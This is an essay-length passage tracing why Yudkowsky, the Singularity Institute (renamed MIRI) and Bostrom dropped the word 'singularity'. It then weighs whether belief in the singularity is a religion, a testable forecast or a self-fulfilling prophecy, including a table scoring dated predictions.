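Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, defended the word, replying that Templeton was assuming a slow transition. If a machine improved itself very rapidly, Atkins argued, people might later identify "75.8 hours in 2018" as the period when everything changed. That period would still not be a mathematical singularity, but it could be dated, unlike Templeton's example. The two men disagreed partly about how fast the change would be, which a new word could not settle. In 2008 Templeton proposed "the Takeoff", because people already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He rejected "spike" because a spike comes back down.

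### Yudkowsky defends the word, divides it and drops it

Yudkowsky at first tried to defend the original meaning. In December 1999, a writer named Swaine told readers of *Dr. Dobb's Journal* that the singularity was the rapid pace of change and the resulting inability to predict what comes next. In a letter the magazine published in March 2000, Yudkowsky granted that people often used the word this way but said it was not the historical meaning.

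In his account, "singularity" first described a mathematical function going to infinity. Physicists then used it for the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Vinge applied the idea of a breakdown to our ability to understand a future with greater minds in it. After that, people brought infinity back in two ways. Some plotted graphs to find the date of the singularity, for example by asking when computers would match the brain (2035) or when materials science would reach the level of single atoms (2040). Others asked what would happen once AIs did the research on computers, and imagined doubling times that kept halving. People combined the two, and soon any graph that shot up to infinity could count as a singularity.

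World population was his best example of the confusion. Past growth fits a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029 much better than it fits an exponential curve. On such a hyperbola, population is proportional to one divided by the number of years left, so it doubles each time that number halves. It should therefore have doubled between 1929 and 1979, again by 2004, and again by the middle of 2016. The first doubling happened roughly on time, but the second did not, because population growth had been slowing since the late 1960s. The curve has a mathematical singularity at a date in the near future but, as Yudkowsky pointed out, it has nothing to do with improving intelligence.

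He understated his own part in this. He wrote that "some, including myself," had speculated about infinity "half-seriously", but the introduction he sent to a stranger in 1996 had ended with infinite computing power and a date of about 2025, the same combination he was now complaining about.

His appeal to history was also weaker than he thought. He credited Vinge with being the first to use the word to talk about the future, and did not mention Ulam's 1958 tribute to von Neumann, which used it in a sense closer to Swaine's than to Yudkowsky's.

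By 2007 Yudkowsky no longer told people which meaning was the real one. In his essay on the three "schools", he still called Vinge's meaning the original, but he listed himself with I. J. Good under a different one. He separated a moderate claim from a strong claim in each school. The strong claims cannot all be true, but the moderate ones fit together well: technology speeds up its own development, at some point it improves intelligence, and the result is stranger than most science fiction.

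| School | Strong claim | What cannot also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when inventions will arrive | That nobody can predict the period after superhuman AI, or that progress then leaves the curve |
| Event horizon | Nobody can predict anything once minds greater than ours exist | That a graph can date later inventions, or that anyone knows how an explosion would unfold |
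| Intelligence explosion | Each improvement in intelligence sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits | That progress keeps to the old curve, or that the period is wholly unpredictable |

His example of extending the trend in computer chips to 2099 shows how accelerating change conflicts with the other two schools. The conflict between those two is less obvious. Anyone who predicts that intelligence will rise steeply until it reaches physical limits is describing the period after superhuman minds appear, and so cannot also hold that this period is absolutely unpredictable. They could consistently hold that the rise is predictable but the actions of the resulting minds are not.

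The strong claim about an explosion also has a definite threshold, since each improvement must lead on average to more than one other. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement starts a series of about ten and the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements. Nobody knew which case would apply to an AI, but people could at least look for evidence.

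Yudkowsky wanted every meaning of the word to come with premises and a conclusion. He criticised the Extropians for defining it as the time when technology develops fastest, because nothing follows from that definition. By this standard, "singularity" was a poor label because a listener could not tell which argument a speaker was relying on, or whether there was one.

Yudkowsky finally gave up the word. In an undated introduction to his work on his website, he writes that it has acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" and tells readers to "forget the word", then describes an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. He recalls that "singularity" had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began in 2000, but his letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* from that year shows that people were already using it loosely.

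Yudkowsky was more specific in an interview from about 2016, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, when Horgan asked how his view of the singularity differed from Kurzweil's. He said nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. He also did not expect the first superhuman minds to come from merging people with machines. He compared this to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which engineers could not even begin to do until a century after the first cars, and which would still leave the horse slower than a car. He thought a good outcome would take hard work, and that it was false to tell people they were heading for one by default. Finally, he called "singularity" a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings packed into it, and said he had stopped using it.

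He cared about only one threshold, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said that no graph showed how close it was, so nobody knew whether it was near or far. In 1998 he had worn a T-shirt with a date on it. He had since changed his mind about the date and about whether the outcome would be good, but he still considered the intelligence explosion a serious possibility.

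### The sale of the Singularity Institute's name

The Institute changed its name as part of a business deal. In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit, the "Singularity Institute brand" and the Institute's web address, and the Institute agreed to find another name (Singularity University, 2012). The Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. The buyer's plans supported his point, since it intended to expand the Summit, until then mainly a conference about AI, to cover energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design.

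Two weeks later Muehlhauser gave members another reason in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*. The Institute had spent most of its twelve years building a movement, and now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers. He summed up the change as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research." Most of the proceeds from the Summit would go to a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. The newsletter also mentions the Institute's earlier paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", so some of its researchers had preferred Good's term before the sale.

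On 30 January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) acknowledged that its staff and supporters liked the old name, but the agreement required a change to prevent confusion with Singularity University. In its market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's work can change. MIRI therefore saw the new name's vagueness as an advantage, and compared the name with others such as the Santa Fe Institute. It did not report how many researchers it had asked. Its mission, to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, stayed the same.

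These announcements do not mention religion or criticise Kurzweil. The Institute was unlikely to criticise him while selling to a university that he had co-founded and served as chancellor, so the lack of criticism is weak evidence of what it thought of him. Confusion with Singularity University was also partly confusion with Kurzweil. Horgan admits that his first interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple.

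The word had been useful to the Institute until shortly before the sale. In 2011 the Singularity Institute still promoted its work by referring to "the growing Singularity movement", and it quoted the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on how influential these ideas were in Silicon Valley. The word attracted supporters and conference audiences but was less helpful for recruiting mathematicians. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists the new name among several changes under Muehlhauser, who also improved the Institute's professionalism and its relations with AI researchers.

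### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom (2014) avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because it had been "used confusedly in many disparate senses" and had gathered an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he could be clearer without the word. He wrote instead about the "singularity-related idea" that interested him, an intelligence explosion and especially machine superintelligence.

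He had already raised this complaint in Hanson's 1998 debate, when he asked which of three meanings of "singularity" Vinge intended. In 2014 he started from only one of them, superintelligence, and not from rapid change or the failure of prediction. He did show a graph of world economic output turning sharply upwards, and he repeated Hanson's estimate of what another jump in growth would bring, but he told readers that his argument did not depend on such curves.

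The "techno-utopian" connotations he described were a particular problem for a book about danger, because a reader who associated the singularity with immortality and abundance might expect good news. The word "superintelligence" refers only to how capable a mind is, not to whether its arrival would be welcome.

### Which reasons mattered most

Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Bostrom all complained that the word had too many meanings. But Yudkowsky knew this by March 2000, and later that year he co-founded an institute with the word in its name. He was still using the word in 2007. So its many meanings alone do not explain why he and the Institute gave it up when they did.

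His change of view about the outcome doesn't explain why he stopped using the word either. By 2001, years before he stopped, he had begun to doubt that a superintelligence would automatically be good.

In the meantime the word had become associated with Kurzweil, whose bestseller appeared in 2005, and with Singularity University, which opened in 2009. In 2000 Yudkowsky could hope to correct a magazine columnist, but ten years later most people who recognised the word had probably learned it from Kurzweil. They would have assumed that Yudkowsky also believed in a predicted date, a smooth curve and a merger with machines, which he did not. This explanation is an inference from the dates, but it also fits Horgan's mistake and the Institute's worry about its brand.

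The word's religious overtones concerned Bostrom, who used the term "millenarian", and annoyed Yudkowsky, who complained about "geek religion" in 2007. The concern about academic respectability shows most clearly in what MIRI reported from its market research. But the word did not keep David Chalmers's 2010 article or the volume *Singularity Hypotheses* out of academic publishing. Both had to define it carefully, which an author needs to do only once, whereas an institute with the word in its name has to explain it to everyone who reads the name.

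Others valued the word's associations. Singularity University paid for the name. Sam Altman used the word to convey the optimism that Bostrom wanted to keep out of his book. When Altman announced in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, he said he had been waiting for it his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive", according to an article from the University of Sydney.

### Did a new name change the idea?

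Bostrom kept the central argument. He quotes Good's 1965 passage about the ultraintelligent machine in full, including the condition about keeping it under control. He compares AI to a train that, on reaching "Humanville Station", is likely to "swoosh right by". That is, he thinks AI will probably move quickly from human-level to far greater intelligence, as Vinge had also expected.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky left out several things that people associated with the singularity, including a date, a smooth curve, a merger with machines and a happy ending. Most importantly, Bostrom left out the claim that nobody can foresee what comes afterwards, which he had criticised in 1998. His book is subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, and choosing a strategy requires some idea of what it will lead to.

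A person could make all these changes without giving up the word, as Chalmers did when he used "singularity" for an intelligence explosion. The new terms made the changes easier for readers to notice and made it easier to say what would count as failure. An intelligence explosion does not occur if each improvement leads to less than one further improvement, whereas the Collison brothers could simply decide that the singularity had begun on 1 January.

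Some researchers have since returned to the mathematical meaning of "singularity". Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "intelligence explosion" for the process and keeps "singularity" for growth with a vertical asymptote, meaning growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. An explosion could therefore transform the world without being a singularity. If each generation of AI takes a year to build the next, only ten generations fit into ten years, and ability remains finite however large the gains are. If each generation takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into a finite time, and even a small fixed gain from each adds up to infinity. If the generations shorten more slowly, taking a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no limit, and a fixed gain from each gives only exponential growth.

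The replacements can become vague too. Bostrom chose "superintelligence" for its precision, but the US government now applies "Super Intelligence" to all AI.

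## Is belief in the singularity a religion, a forecast or a self-fulfilling claim?

Bostrom disliked the religious overtones of "singularity", and other critics treat the belief itself as a religion. People who hold it usually reply that it is a forecast, which evidence can support or refute. Some scholars are less interested in whether the belief is true than in its effects, because investors and governments who expect superhuman AI may fund its development and so help to bring it about. These views are compatible, since a belief can resemble a religion and still come true, partly because people acted on it.

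### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many American evangelicals expect the Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven before the disasters of the last days. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Shalizi (1999) used the phrase to explain the singularity in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross called their 2012 comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*, and that wording is now more familiar.

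In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion of the 2012 novel, Stross wrote that MacLeod said he had got the phrase from elsewhere, but Stross could not remember the source. The comparison with religion is older than MacLeod's novel. In December 1996 a member of the Extropians list wrote, "There is no heaven, there will be no Singularity." Yudkowsky answered that his views came from his experience of differences in intelligence, "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse".

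The rest of his answer made the comparison look better. He told the list that every argument against the singularity came from "your merely human mind". A believer can dismiss any objection that way, much as one can say that God's plans are beyond human understanding. It also counts against his own arguments, which came from a human mind too. (He did admit in the same message that he might be wrong.)

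Stross later made a more useful criticism. In *Dude, you broke the future* (2018), he called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and said that the story of the AI singularity depends at several points on "and then a miracle happens". A miracle here is a step without a mechanism, so readers can look for those steps and supporters can respond by supplying the mechanism.

### Apocalyptic AI

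Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed comparison in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which sets the books of Moravec and Kurzweil beside ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. Both groups of texts present a coming change as near, certain and good. In the ancient texts, evil forces make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat those forces and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In Moravec and Kurzweil's books, the body makes people suffer because it limits what they can learn and then dies, but technology will soon free them from it and they will live forever as software in a virtual world. Both writers also expect to bring back the dead by simulating them accurately enough.

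Kurzweil is open about the religious side of his work, which he has called a "spiritual quest". In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) recount that he replied "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

Geraci also argues that Western writers imagine this future because they grew up among Christian ideas about the end of the world. His best evidence comes from Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals for robots when factories first installed them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the Buddha-nature within them". Robots had a place in religious life there without anyone expecting them to bring about the end of history. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci says that scholars need considerably more data.

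The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil much better than I. J. Good or Vinge. Good argued for an intelligence explosion without predicting resurrection or promising that people would survive. The idea also has roots in biology. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces it to the English writer Samuel Butler, who read *The Origin of Species* soon after it came out and applied it to machinery. In 1863 Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors", and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. John W. Campbell, the editor who rejected Vinge's story about a superhuman, wrote fiction in this tradition. In a 1935 story, people set a machine to design better versions of itself and come to treat it as a god. The machine leaves the planet so that they can learn to manage without it.

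### The TESCREAL bundle

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres apply the religious comparison to a much larger group. They coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and made their case in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through space. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people in the far future.

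Gebru and Torres argue that these seven outlooks share members, ancestors and a promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Morris's *What is TESCREALism* summarises their claim that this bundle of outlooks inherited its idea of intelligence from the eugenics movement and has authoritarian implications. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres describes the bundle as a "secular religion" that has shaped all the major AI companies. In Torres's view, people who expect AGI to save humanity and people who expect it to kill everyone belong to the same tradition, though they hold different doctrines about the end of the world.

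Yudkowsky's career supports the idea of a family quarrel. He reversed his opinion of what a superintelligence would do to people, but he never gave up the premise that it would determine their fate. His example is also a problem for the larger claim that the bundle drives the race to build AGI, because he wants a treaty to stop that race. Someone who shares the bundle's beliefs might work for an AI company or campaign against it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. We can probably infer from it who has read whom, but to explain the race we would need to identify which of the shared beliefs leads people to build AGI.

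*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Torres and Gebru's own talk of millenarianism echoes theological and ideological debates of the early and mid-twentieth century. That resemblance would not make them wrong about AI companies, just as a resemblance to Christianity does not make Kurzweil wrong about computers.

### Why the resemblance matters less than critics think

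Saying that the singularity sounds like the Rapture does not by itself deny any premise of the argument for an intelligence explosion. This is the standard reply to the comparison, and it follows from Chalmers's method, although he did not discuss religion when he laid out the argument. He wrote that setting out the argument as premises and a conclusion shows what opponents must deny. They can say that people will never build human-level AI, that it would not lead to anything much better, or that something will get in the way. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, for example, denied a premise when he argued from a theorem in logic that no machine can match a human mind, although Chalmers thinks he was mistaken.

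Even so, the resemblance is a reason for caution. People have wrongly predicted many times that the world was about to change completely, so a new prediction of this kind should start with a low probability. A member of the Extropians list recognized this problem in about February 2000, writing that every believer says that this time it really will happen, and that people who expect a singularity say the same. The member added, "But we probably really are right."

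That sentence is funny because any sect could have written it, but evidence of a kind that sects lack could justify it. The Millerites, an American movement that expected Christ to return in 1844, had no partial results to show in 1843. People who expect superhuman AI can point to machines that do more each year and that anyone can test. That evidence can greatly raise a low starting probability, though it does not by itself establish that runaway self-improvement will follow.

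The novelist David Brin took a similar position in Hanson's 1998 debate. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he placed the idea in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence, through prayer, good behaviour, mental discipline and, most recently, technology. He still called Vinge's version "a worthy contribution".

Kevin Kelly suggested another warning sign: people who predict a utopian future always predict that it will arrive before they die. A participant in the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted this from the *New York Times*. Kurzweil, who hopes medicine will keep him alive, will be 97 in 2045. Good would have been in his eighties at the end of the twentieth century, and Vinge, who died in 2024, would have been in his eighties in 2030. The historian Henry Adams is an exception, since he was about 70 when he chose a date more than a century away.

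### The record of dated forecasts

Forecasters differ from prophets mainly in accepting that they can be wrong by a certain day. Some of those days have now passed.

| Who, and when | Forecast | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1909 | Technological progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | Wrong |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, before the end of the twentieth century | The machine did not arrive |
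| Moravec, 1988 | A supercomputer with the brain's computing power by 2010 | Right about speed, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open; AI is superhuman at some tasks but not in general |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots that reason as well as people by about 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open; AI is ahead of most experts in mathematics but still fails many timed everyday tasks |
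| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Modis, 2005 | Internet use levels off at about 72 per cent of people | Wrong; about 92 per cent of Americans use it |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI before 2100 more likely than not, but a surprise before 2040 | Open; the surprise now looks quite possible |

Everyone in the table who set a date before 2026 for the whole transformation was wrong. These misses are weaker evidence against the singularity than they seem, because we would see the same ones whether it arrives in 2030 or never.

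Adams's failed forecast extrapolated from the growth of coal production, and Yudkowsky's from the growth of computing speed. Moravec's first forecast shows that computing speed was not enough. In *Mind Children* he put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations a second. The fastest supercomputers passed that figure by 2002, eight years ahead of his date of 2010, but no human-level machine appeared in either year. Chalmers argued in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

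Vinge's forecast has two deadlines. The thirty years in the abstract of Vinge (1993) ran out in March 2023. Somebody could argue that the means to create superhuman intelligence existed by then, since that year's language models led to today's systems, but his prediction that the human era would end shortly afterwards has not come true. The wider window in the body of the essay has four years left.

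Sceptics have done no better when they made specific predictions. Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and predicted a plateau much too early. In *The Singularity Is Far*, a response to Kurzweil's book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson granted that people might have superintelligent AI "a century hence", but thought it less likely than his fellow enthusiasts did. He may still be right, though an AI system has since proved a conjecture that he helped to pose in 2008.

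Recent forecasts about AI have mostly been too cautious. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it", scored 18 months of them. The public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the FrontierMath test by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

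Anyone who discounted AI forecasts because Good and Yudkowsky had been too early would have predicted those 18 months badly. But higher revenue and test scores do not amount to a singularity. People can underestimate a technology's progress for several years and still be right that progress will slow before the technology transforms everything.

Critics who call the belief a religion usually have Kurzweil in mind, yet he has risked being proved wrong more than almost anyone else who uses the word. He predicted human-level AI by 2029, so we can check his forecast in three years if people agree on what "human-level" means. Nobody can do the same with Altman's and Musk's 2026 claims, because they are undefined.

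### How a belief could bring about what it predicts

Fisher and Severini are less interested in dates. They divide people into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is certain, and weak ones think it likely. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To expect AGI soon, a person has to assume that something non-biological can be intelligent, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that new ideas will keep arriving faster than new obstacles.
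2. Science cannot prove these assumptions, so the evidence does not force anyone to accept them.
3. People who do accept them have a strong reason to hurry, because whoever builds AGI first may gain an enormous advantage.
4. Their rivals see them hurrying and do the same.
5. If AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

The last three steps use Vinge's argument from competition but change its starting point. Vinge thought the technology's real advantages would drive people to keep developing it, whereas Fisher and Severini argue that people's belief in those advantages is enough.

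Step 2 is the one that people who follow I. J. Good's reasoning would dispute, and they have a point. Whether ideas come faster than obstacles can partly be measured. Fisher and Severini themselves cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is evidence on the other side. These figures don't settle what will happen over decades, but they should change how confident a reasonable person is.

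Fisher and Severini also describe how expert surveys can make a belief look like a finding. Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for a date and relied on such surveys instead. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and only 31 per cent of those asked in the more recent survey replied. If people who already took AGI seriously were more likely to attend those conferences and to reply, the surveys partly measured how far the older belief had spread, and Bostrom's readers then took the result as independent expert opinion.

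### Money, careers and policy

Geraci gives the best-documented example of such a belief reaching a government, although it concerns nanotechnology. The US Congress invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a national nanotechnology programme it was considering. The resulting act, signed into law in December 2003, mentions concerns about hyperintelligent machines. Geraci says that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. In 2007 a report from Congress's Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity as a reason to consider the field important. The belief also attracted ambitious people. More than 1,200 applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate course.

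Geraci concludes that these ideas will influence policy "regardless of whether a singularity ever occurs". He is probably right, and his example shows that a prediction can influence policy without coming true. Nanotechnology received funding but did not produce the machines that the Extropians expected. Spending can make a prediction come true only if the thing predicted is possible and lack of money was holding it up.

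In AI, the link from belief to results is stronger. In February 2023 Altman posted on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when few took the goal seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one man's recollection, and it may be slanted because Yudkowsky is a critic. But Altman was there when OpenAI began, and if he is even partly right, Yudkowsky sped up the work, though he had turned from trying to make the singularity happen to trying to prevent it.

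The belief can also have the opposite effect. In *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, Yudkowsky (1997) recalled a warning on the Extropians list, which he attributed to Sandberg, that the idea of the singularity could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". He had dismissed the warning until a professor he knew read his web page, liked it, and said he might retire. Today some of the people most convinced that superintelligence is possible are campaigning for a ban on it, and if they succeed, their belief will have helped to prevent the singularity.

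### Would competition have been enough?

The rival explanation is that companies and armies want better machines, and would pay for them even if nobody had ever heard of a singularity. Samuel Butler made this argument in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin quote him as saying that man spends an "incalculable amount of labour" on making machines breed better, because he "believes that his interest lies in that direction". In Butler's account, nobody has to want the final result, because it is enough for each owner to want a slightly better machine than the one he has.

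To separate the two explanations, we would need cases in which belief and profit favor different decisions. One such case is an AI laboratory's early years, when it has no product and investors must decide whether to fund a distant goal. If most of those who invested already expected superintelligence, and others with the same information declined, belief made a difference. Private letters and board minutes would be better evidence than speeches, since founders have good reason to tell the public that the future is certain. It would also help to compare companies now. If firms whose leaders dismiss the idea of a singularity spend as much on AI as firms whose leaders expect one, commercial competition probably explains most of the spending.

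Nobody seems to have made these comparisons systematically. I read Altman's account and Todd's revenue figures as suggesting a change over time, but they don't justify giving either cause all the credit.

When DeepMind and OpenAI were looking for their first funding, there were no profits from AGI to compete for, so somebody had to believe in it. Now that AI companies have tens of billions of dollars in revenue, a chief executive who thought the singularity was nonsense would still have good reason to want their company to build better models than its competitors.
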